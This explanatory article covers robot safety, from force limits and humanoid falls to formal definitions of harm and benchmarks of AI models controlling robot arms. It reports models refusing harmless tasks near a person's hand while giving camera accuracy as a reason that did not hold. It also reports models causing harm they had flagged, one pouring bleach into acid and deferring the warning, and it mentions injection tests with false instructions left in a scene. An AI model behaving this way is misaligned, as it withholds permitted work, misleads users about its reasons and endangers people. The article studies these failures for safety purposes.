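A robot could adjust its speed if it could detect which body part it was about to hit and whether that part was free to move. Most factory systems cannot do this, so careful engineers assume the worst. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this would slow a light research arm, the Franka Emika Panda, with no load. The arm could move at about 1.5 metres per second on average if the system could detect that only a chest was at risk and that the person could recoil. If the system could not rule out trapping a face, the limit would be 0.10 metres per second, and moving a part by one metre would take ten seconds. An employer might well prefer a fast arm behind a fence, which protects people while production runs but brings back the problem of protecting the person who goes inside to clear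 a jam.

### A gentle arm holding a knife

The force limits assume fairly blunt contact. Pressure, which is force divided by area, damages skin, and a sharp edge concentrates the force on a tiny area. For example, 50 newtons spread over half a square centimetre is 100 newtons per square centimetre, which Ferraro and colleagues say is below the pain threshold everywhere the Mainz researchers tested. The same 50 newtons on a blade edge 2 cm long and 0.1 mm wide is 2,500 newtons per square centimetre.

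ISO therefore sets limits on pressure as well as on force. IBF Solutions describes the pressure limits as particularly important for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, but they may not be enough even when engineers use them correctly. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly with a flat metal tip of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges, so they did not measure what happens when a sharp corner strikes someone at speed. Zanella and colleagues also note that the force figures in ISO's table assume a contact area of about one square centimetre. An engineer who uses those figures without working out the real area will overestimate the safe speed for a pointed tool.

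German accident insurers have since paid for tests with blunt and "semi-sharp" impacts to check the estimated limits against measurements. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. But even good data on semi-sharp corners would not make a blade acceptable. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports that Nelson Shea said a robot handling a knife could not work beside people without a guard, even if the robot was weak and force-limited.

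Designing a robot's body to be safe is not enough if the robot can pick up dangerous objects. In a factory, an engineer knows in advance that the arm will handle blades and can put up a guard. A household robot that can pick up anything in a kitchen might hold a sponge one minute and a knife the next, with the same force limits for both. Its safety then depends partly on whether its software correctly identifies what it is holding.

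### Robots that fall over

Speed and separation monitoring, emergency stops and protective stops all depend on a stopped robot being safe. An arm bolted to the floor is nearly safe once stopped, because its brakes hold its joints in place. The main remaining danger is to someone it has already trapped.

A two-legged humanoid robot's motors have to keep correcting its balance, so if an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls over and may land on the person who pressed the button.

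If an 80 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 joules of energy (80 × 9.81 × 0.8). Under the F²/2k formula, the force limits for the chest correspond to about 0.4 joules for sustained contact and 1.6 joules for brief contact. The fall therefore releases about 400 to 1,600 times as much energy as the limits allow a robot to put into somebody's chest.

Only part of that energy would reach a person, since the floor and the robot's joints would absorb much of it. But if 1% went into someone's chest, that would still be 6.3 joules, or four times the higher limit. That might not cause a serious injury, because the limits mark the start of pain, but a direct hit from most of the robot's weight could. The robot might also end up lying on the person, pressing down with up to 785 newtons until somebody lifted it off.

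Humanoid makers told The Wall Street Journal that they knew of no humanoid that had killed or seriously hurt anyone, according to a July 2026 report carried by Mint. That is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids were in workplaces at the time and some of those worked in enclosures. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage.

In June 2026 a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a public show in China's Xinjiang region kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and reports that the child doubled over in pain but was not badly hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If they were right, the robot performed its kick with a child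 in the way. A barrier or a larger gap between the robot and the audience would have prevented the injury.

In another case, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and hit a man in the nose, drawing blood. The man, apparently its operator, had tried to catch it. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* quotes Eren Chen, who claims to work for Booster Robotics. Chen blames the robot's training, which he says rewards it for doing "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen may have a commercial interest in criticising Unitree, and nobody has shown that the training caused this particular kick. But his explanation is plausible, since other videos show fallen G1s thrashing similarly. If Chen is right, training meant to keep the robot from lying helpless on the floor created a hazard for people nearby.

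Manufacturers have proposed several remedies for falls. One comes from Neura Robotics, which makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told The Wall Street Journal that if a joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This could keep most of the fall's 630 joules from reaching someone standing a metre away, though it does not reduce the total energy. It would do less to protect a person holding on to the robot. A complete power failure would also make this response harder, because the robot needs working motors to regain its balance.

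Other companies use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in its robots' wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robots will not fall. This design is much closer to the first step in ISO 12100, since a low, wide base stays upright without help from software, but the robot can't climb stairs. Cobot, which makes wheeled robots with arms for hospitals and factories, also limits them to walking speed and gives them a fairly weak grip.

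The standards do not yet fully cover robots that balance. ISO 10218 can cover the arms of a humanoid in a factory, but not the hazards created when the robot moves around. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, has a separate chapter on stability.

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power. It covers robots that walk on two or four legs or balance on wheels. Work officially started in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference in Seoul that the target for publication was about May 2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, so its requirements could still change a good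 deal.

Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a show like the one in Xinjiang, with children standing next to the robot. It also leaves out household robots and robots that a person steers by remote control. A second part, on how companies should install and use the robots the standard does cover, will come later.

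## Why is a rule against harming people hard to program?

A weak motor makes a robot arm safer whatever its software does. But people who ask for robots that cannot attack anyone are often thinking of an instruction in the program that forbids harm.

The best-known rule against harming people comes from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround", published in March 1942, which set out the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless that conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

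The laws fail in that same story. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium for their failing life-support system. They word the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy's makers had also strengthened the Third Law because the robot was so expensive. The area near the selenium pool is dangerous, so Speedy approaches until the two laws balance, then runs in circles at that distance. One of the men breaks the loop by putting himself in danger in the deadly heat, because the First Law outranks the other two.

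Speedy gets stuck even though it fully understands the laws. It can recognise a man, foresee that the heat will kill him, and count his death as harm. A programmer would have to build each of these abilities into a real robot.

### The rule as a program

A first attempt might look like this:

```
for each action the robot could take, including standing still:
    for each object nearby:
        if is_human(object) and harm(predict(action, object)) > limit:
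            reject the action
```

The loop is easy to write, but `is_human`, `predict`, `harm` and `limit` are only names for programs that somebody still has to write. The program also has no way to choose the least bad option if every action, including standing still, fails the test.

### Is it a person?

A rough test for detecting people is easy to mistake for a reliable one. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from a rescue-robotics centre, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat, so it would presumably have avoided a stove too.

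Even much better sensors may not settle whether an object is a person. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her as the car approached at about 44 mph (20 metres per second).

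| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
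| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

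Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at the speed it was travelling. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added that delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

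The NTSB named the test operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). If so, engineers were able to fix this particular flaw, but only after Herzberg's death.

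### What will happen next?

Even a robot that could identify people perfectly would still have to predict what each of its actions would do to them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested this kind of prediction with small mobile robots. They gave one robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which it used to predict the results of its own possible actions and of the movements of a second robot, which stood in for a human.

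The ethical robot followed a short rule. If all its actions left the "human" equally safe, it took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. The experimenters marked a virtual hole on the floor and sent the human towards it. Every time, the robot left its own route, successfully headed the human off and then carried on to its goal.

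Then the experimenters added a second human, also heading for the hole. Winfield (2014), in the blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports 33 runs. The robot saved one human in 16 and both in three. In the other 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save one. It would start towards one human, detect the other, change course and arrive too late for both, much as Speedy got stuck between two laws.

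The team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. The experiment illustrates how a sensible rule can fail when a situation involves one more person than its programmers planned for. It doesn't prove that robots can't handle such dilemmas, since an instruction to finish the rescue already under way would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures.

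A robot that can predict harm can also use the prediction to cause it. In a later experiment, a robot waved its arms to stop a player from choosing the wrong button. The experimenters could make the robot competitive or aggressive instead by changing one line of code.

### What counts as harm?

A rule against cutting skin would forbid surgery. A rule against leaving people worse off would allow most surgery, but the robot would then need to know how the patient would have fared without it. Vaccination is harder to judge because the injection hurts everyone slightly and helps only those who would otherwise have caught the disease, and nobody can say in advance who they are. If a roofer asks a robot to pass up a ladder, passing it exposes the roofer to the risk of a fall, while refusing costs the roofer a day's pay and overrides a choice that an adult is entitled to make.

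Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a medical example to show why counting good and bad outcomes isn't enough. Half the people with a certain disease die without treatment. Of every 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Either way 80 patients survive, but ten of the 20 whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a program that only counts survivors would rate the two equally.

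Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the robot had taken some default action, such as giving no treatment. If U measures how well off the person is, then

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

averaged over the ways the default might have turned out. The robot then maximises U − λ × harm, where λ sets how averse it is to causing harm. With λ at 9, it would need to expect ten units of benefit for every unit of harm.

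This improves on a bare instruction not to harm, because a programmer could in principle compute it. But it requires a model of cause and effect, and somebody has to choose λ and the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. It will crash in eight seconds, and its owner, Bob, needs up to ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the default is that the car does nothing, Bob is better off, because the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob argues that if the car had warned him, he could have swerved and escaped unhurt, and with a warning as the default, the car harmed him.

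Beckers and colleagues' definition leaves the default open, which they consider a strength because the definition can then express what people actually disagree about in cases such as euthanasia. That seems right for a court reviewing one accident, but a programmer has to choose the default in advance, for situations nobody has yet described.

Even an agreed default can give a strange answer. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, so by a simple comparison they were not harmed. The researchers avoid this result with a more careful test of causation, which can hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. They also quote the philosopher Bradley, who called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted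 to replace it.

### The First Law as a list of conditions

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to avoid defining harm in general. They added two kinds of constraint to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A `dont-disturb` constraint specifies a condition that the robot must never make false, even if a person orders it to. A `restore` constraint specifies a condition, such as a drawer being closed, that the robot may make false along the way but should make true again by the end, unless a direct order conflicts with it.

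Their main example is a software agent that has to free up disk space without destroying any file that lacks a backup. Before the planner adds "delete this paper" to its plan, it checks every effect of that action against every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- *Confront*: the effect occurs only under certain conditions, so the planner makes sure they don't hold.
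- *Evade*: the planner adds a step that keeps the constraint satisfied, such as backing up the paper first.
- *Refuse*: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Each check is quick. The constraints can never contradict each other because they only forbid new damage. But the method assumes the robot has complete and correct information, its actions have predictable results, and nothing except the robot changes the world.

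Those assumptions fail around an industrial robot. Suppose the constraint is "nobody is inside the fence, or the arm has no power". The planner confirms that the area is empty and switches the arm on. A worker then climbs over the fence, as the operator in Michigan got past the rail in 1984. The constraint is now false, but no action in the plan caused this, so the planner would find nothing to repair. Uncertainty is also a problem, because any movement of a powerful arm has some tiny chance of injuring somebody. A ban on any risk of injury would forbid all movement, so the programmer has to set a `limit` above zero and decide how much risk is tolerable.

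The second half of the First Law, about harm through inaction, was even harder for Weld and Etzioni. They considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the robot would step in when somebody else was about to break one. But the robot would not know what those people were trying to do, and might tidy up around someone who was still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. They expected users to find such a robot "extremely annoying". They presented the paper as a call to arms and listed many open questions.

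### Keeping people's options open

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose giving the robot a quantity to increase instead of a law to obey. *Empowerment* measures how much someone's actions could affect what they later perceive. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions A and their later sensations S:

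E = max I(A; S)

where the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among their actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person could bring about within a set time. Someone who could reach eight places has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a robot parks in a doorway and cuts off four of them, that falls to 2 bits. Someone pinned against a pole has one possible outcome and 0 bits, and so does a dead person.

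A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high would tend not to block, trap or kill them, even though nobody has given it a definition of harm. It might also help them. In one simulation, a laser barred a person's way but could not damage the robot, and the person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam. Confining people for their own protection would leave them with low empowerment, according to an article in The Conversation.

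Salge and Polani acknowledge the difficulties. The robot still has to identify the human and model what that person can do and perceive, so `is_human` and `predict` are as hard to write as before. The robot's behaviour also depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. A patient under anaesthetic has no options for an hour, so a robot that looked only a few minutes ahead would have reason to prevent the operation. Looking further ahead takes far more computation.

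Salge and Polani also add two quantities: the robot's own empowerment, which stands in for Asimov's Third Law, and the person's influence over the robot, which stands in for the Second. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each of the three. In a video game that combined such measures, a computer-controlled companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and only then dealt with the attackers. Asimov's laws would forbid that order, though they argue that the player might prefer a small wound to losing the companion.

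Some options are also not worth having. By their account, an agent might value being able to jump off a cliff even if it never would. A robot that applied the same reasoning to a toddler might open the stair gate to give the child more options.

A robot that helps one person may harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment by moving boxes around a grid, with a bystander present. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids. The grids are small and easy to block, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real buildings. But a real robot could plausibly clear its owner's path by pushing boxes into someone else's.

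More recent proposals try to account for everyone. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) combine many people's long-term power in a way that penalizes inequality, and cautiously suggest that this might be safer than giving an AI system a goal directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the theory further and faults the original measure for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals. Choosing how to add up people's power is a moral decision, like choosing the default in a definition of harm.

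### Learned controllers have no place for the rule

A learned controller poses a further problem because it has no handwritten instructions to which a programmer could add a rule against harming people.

Programmers can put the rule into the training instead. For example, they could give a simulated arm one point for every parcel it moves and take away 1,000 points whenever it touches a simulated person. That penalty is a line of code in the training program, but the finished robot doesn't contain it. The robot contains parameters that scored well in the situations that came up during training. Programmers can also record people operating the arm carefully, stopping it whenever a colleague leans in, and train the controller to imitate them.

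Training helps a lot with `is_human`, because trained networks recognise people in photographs far better than any handwritten description does. But somebody still has to decide which recorded events count as harm, and the 1,000 points serve the same purpose as λ. Rewards can also fail to match what their designers intended.

Examples also leave gaps that are hard to find. If everyone in the training data stood upright, the training did little to determine what the arm will do near a kneeling worker. An engineer can find out only by thinking to test that case. More varied examples help, but Richens and colleagues prove that learning programs that cannot reason about what would otherwise have happened will choose harmful actions after certain changes in circumstances. Foundation models accept rules in ordinary language, but how they respond to those rules also depends on their training.

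### A rule that can afford false alarms

A rule against harm can be useful without being perfect. Doctors and drivers also work without an exact definition of harm, and lawyers still argue over the word. In practice, a rule's usefulness depends on how often it fails and how serious its mistakes are.

A narrow machine can often replace the whole program with something much cruder:

```
if anything is inside the area: stop
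```

Unlike a rule against harming people, a rule that stops a robot arm whenever something enters its workspace doesn't require the robot to recognize humans, predict anything or define harm. It treats every intrusion as dangerous, even a dropped glove. Stopping is also nearly always safe for an arm bolted to the floor.

The drawback is false alarms. As a hypothetical example, if gloves and loose packaging stopped an arm 20 times in an eight-hour shift, for 30 seconds each time, the factory would lose ten minutes, or about 2% of the shift. Many employers would accept that loss, but a car that braked hard for no reason 20 times a day would be dangerous. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed sudden braking,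 but needless stops would surely have caused more rear-end collisions.

Some machines can use a rule of intermediate complexity. The car in Tempe came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, which was designed only to brake for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals in its path. Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two radars might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not have prioritised between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would have had to perform very badly to produce the actual outcome.

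The crude rule has limits even in a factory. It doesn't protect anyone the sensors miss, and it has to cover restarting as well as stopping. The forklift involved in a 2015 death had stopped correctly for an obstruction, but it killed a worker when it restarted by itself. Requiring someone outside the area to press a button before the machine moves again would prevent many such accidents.

Outside the factory, stopping may be the wrong thing to do. The Conversation describes a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision and a care robot that has to catch an old person who is falling. A care robot that stopped whenever somebody came within reach could never help anyone out of bed, so its makers have to write or train a longer program than one that only stops the robot.

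## How safely do AI models act when they control robots?

A robot that works outside a fence needs a better rule than stopping whenever something comes near. Foundation models make such a rule more achievable by providing rough versions of the functions it needs. They can recognise people in a picture (`is_human`), predict what an action will do (`predict`), and explain why it might hurt someone (`harm`).

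In tests, many AI models use robots to do dangerous things that they would advise against in conversation. Separate safety checks prevent much of this harm, but the tests are too small to show how much harm remains.

### From a request to a movement

When a foundation model controls a robot, it usually acts as the planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes one such model from Google DeepMind. Developers give the model a list of tools, such as a navigation program or a learned controller that moves the arms. The model receives continuous video, chooses the next step, and calls a tool to carry it out. It then uses the video to judge whether the step succeeded and whether to retry it.

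Other systems use a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct the arm step by step. The model receives camera images, proposes one movement or short skill, and receives new images after the arm carries it out.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and the shortest route goes over a laptop. As with the soft toy on the hot stove, the route would pass a collision check, but a small spill could ruin the laptop. Limits on speed and force do not solve this problem either, because an arm can put a phone into a bowl of water gently.

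*Semantic safety* means avoiding actions that are dangerous because of their context, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or putting a phone in water.

### Rules in ordinary language

Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not program Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Foundation models accept English, so they can be given a *robot constitution*, a list of safety rules in ordinary language that they are told to follow when controlling a robot.

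Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, developed a way to write these lists automatically at Google DeepMind:

1. They take an ordinary photograph of a home or office.
2. An AI model proposes a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.
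4. The model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

A program then merges the rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. To amend a rule, a model generates a case in which the rule gives the wrong answer, adds an exception, and looks for another case. For Asimov's First Law, the model's case was life-saving surgery, and its amendment told the robot to minimise harm.

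The researchers also used reports from about 100 American hospitals, which record roughly 500,000 injuries a year. A model turned these reports into test questions, such as whether someone should slice carrots without using the slicer's guard. Injury reports can supply rules too, but the robot constitutions in the tests came entirely from the pictures. These constitutions still helped with the injury questions, and one raised the agreement of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with human judgement from 89.7% to 94.7%.

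### What a 16% gap means

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the full set of questions, which they called the ASIMOV benchmark. The model judged whether each instruction was undesirable. With the best constitution, 84.3% of its answers matched people's.

That figure is the average of two tests. Agreement was 87.7% in normal use. It was 80.9% when the researchers imitated a model with bad values by telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution.

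Without a constitution, the model's answers matched people's 83.6% of the time in normal use, and the best constitution removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. Asimov's three laws scored 85.1%. The best constitution helped far more in the reversed test, where the model without rules scored 33.6%. A specific rule, such as staying inside a fence, leaves less room for a model to interpret what is good. But the best constitution had about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for people to check.

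"Undesirable" covers more than injury, and many of the questions describe unusual situations, so the 16% gap does not mean that one robot action in six would hurt somebody. The errors also include needless refusals. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

Needless refusals could still be a serious problem. Suppose a household robot considers 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and misjudges 12.3% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, which is the error rate in normal use. It would carry out about one dangerous action and refuse about 122 harmless ones. A real robot would probably do better on routine actions, but its owner might switch off the rules long before the 122nd refusal.

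### Pictures, video and the robot's own limits

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made a harder version called ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos, and 164 pictures, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do.

Three of the leading AI models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. They were worse at judging how an action would change the danger, where the top score was 74%. Accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40% lower for GPT-5.

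The models struggled most with the pictures. A typical instruction told the model that its robot could not lift anything over 20 kg, then asked it to point to the objects it could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers included at least one forbidden object. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, and it broke the limits less often than any of the major models. This suggests that the models lacked practice with robots' physical limits, and that developers can fix at least part of the problem with little extra training.

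Google DeepMind has since reported progress. Its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear, according to Hansen and Xu. A new test for planners measures whether they refuse unsafe tool calls and ask for human help when uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026).

ER 2 is still weak at timing. When it had to find the moment something happened in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking briskly covers about 1.5 metres in that time, so a planner like this should not replace the fast sensors that keep a moving arm away from people.

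### Models that recognise the danger and act anyway

The ASIMOV tests evaluate models' judgements, but a robot also has to act on them. Several studies from late 2026 found a large gap between models' judgements and their actions.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave six models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 72% of the requests in text, but refused in 18% of 612 trials when they controlled a physical robot's gripper.

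Part of the explanation is that the written requests named the objects, whereas the robot's model had to recognise them. But in simulation, giving the model a list of the objects made almost no difference. The models also failed to apply their knowledge of hazards to their visual input. They went ahead in 174 physical trials with the burner and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models cited these hazards in text.

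*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested how AI models handle instructions that sound harmless but are dangerous in a particular scene, such as moving a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. It gave six models eleven such tasks, first as chat questions and then in increasingly realistic settings, up to control of a simulated robot arm. The share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm.

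Nearly all of that increase came from three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%. Three models available only through their developers showed no measurable increase, so controlling a robot does not always make a model less safe. Two of those three, both GPT models, avoided an increase partly by being cautious, and they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the arm.

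In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. In one such run, DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its final report.

### RoboRisk: 92 simulated tasks and 13 real ones

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, ran a broader test called RoboRisk. It has five types of task.

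| Type of task | What the robot should do | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | Refuse a dangerous task, such as putting a phone in water | 29 | 3 |
| Plan repair | Find a safe way to do an acceptable task, such as carrying a drink around a laptop | 21 | 4 |
| Execution-time hazard | React when the scene changes, such as when a cat jumps into the basket | 15 | 2 |
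| Injection | Ignore false instructions that someone has left in the scene | 12 | 2 |
| Sequential memory | Remember earlier facts, such as an allergy or a hot pan | 15 | 2 |

The *harm rate* is the share of runs in which the robot did harm or created a clear risk of it. Carrying a knife over someone's hand counts, even if nothing falls. In some types of task, trying to pick up the dangerous object also counts, even if the robot stops afterwards. The harm rate is therefore higher than an injury rate would be. The researchers used silicone knives, fake liquids and a mannequin for the physical tests, so no one was in danger.

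The researchers tested six models, though not all on both simulated and physical tasks. The models ran each simulated task three times, for 276 runs, and each physical task once. "Alone" means without LEASH, the researchers' safety system.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical robot, alone | Physical robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
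| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

On their own, the models had harm rates from 9% (Gemini 4 Argon in simulation) to 77% (Grok 4.7 on the physical robot). These figures come from different tests, so they don't fairly compare the two models. The physical rates are also very imprecise. Grok 4.7's rate is based on 10 harmful runs out of 13, which is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 95%. GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early physical trials that the researchers left it out to protect the robot and its operators.

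Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. It also put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy one round earlier. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip.

Plan repair was by far the hardest type of task in simulation for the two strongest GPT models, with harm rates of 32% for Astra and 52% for Sol. Both were better at recognising that a task was dangerous than at finding a safe way to do an ordinary one. This is worrying for household robots because most requests at home are for ordinary tasks.

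### LEASH and its three checks

LEASH is a *guardrail*, a separate check that can block a proposed action because of its meaning. A small, fast AI model looks at the camera images and gives each proposal a safety score between 0 and 1. The robot can go ahead only if the score is above a threshold. The checks happen at three points:

- The *task gate* reviews the instruction before planning starts. It can end the task.
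- The *action gate* reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to think of something else or stop.
- The *commit gate* pauses a longer skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours, since the scene may have changed after the skill began.

In the example of the cup and the laptop, the task gate approves the request because moving a cup is harmless. The action gate rejects the route over the laptop, and the planner proposes a detour. The commit gate then checks that the cup is above the coaster before the gripper opens.

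With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2% to zero, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. The average run for Astra and Sol together took about 249 seconds, only four seconds longer than without LEASH. Grok 4.7 also improved but still did harm in 38% of its physical runs.

The gates may not account for most of LEASH's effect. LEASH also gives the planner and the gates the same list of 13 safety rules, in effect a short robot constitution, and the models without LEASH did not get this list. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules and the gates separately. Their records suggest that the rules mattered a great deal, because the task gate blocked only about half of the dangerous tasks in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves.

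### Robots that will not work near people

Two of the physical tasks involved a person's hand. In one, the robot had to move a cleaver around the hand, and in the other it had to place a small knife close to it. Without LEASH, every model except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving the arm, while Grok tried both and caused harm in both.

The same models refused far less often in simulation, where GPT-6 Astra safely completed 30 of 36 similar runs. When asked why they had refused, the models gave the accuracy of the cameras and their calibration as the reason. But with the same cameras, they started at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overly cautious around people.

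A robot that refuses every task near a person could not hand a nurse a pair of scissors, though refusing to move a cleaver past someone's hand is a sensible mistake.

Refusals also make harm rates look better, because a robot that does nothing does no harm. The four models that did no harm on the physical robot under LEASH succeeded in only 11 of the 13 tasks and failed the two with a hand. Dream-1, a commercial robot-control model, did no harm in 39 simulated runs of an adapted test, but it succeeded in only 28% of them.

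### What a clean test proves

If every run has the same chance p of harm, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A robot that did harm in about 21% of tasks would still have roughly a 5% chance of completing all 13 runs of the physical test without doing harm. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the physical robot, from two harmful runs to none, could easily be luck.

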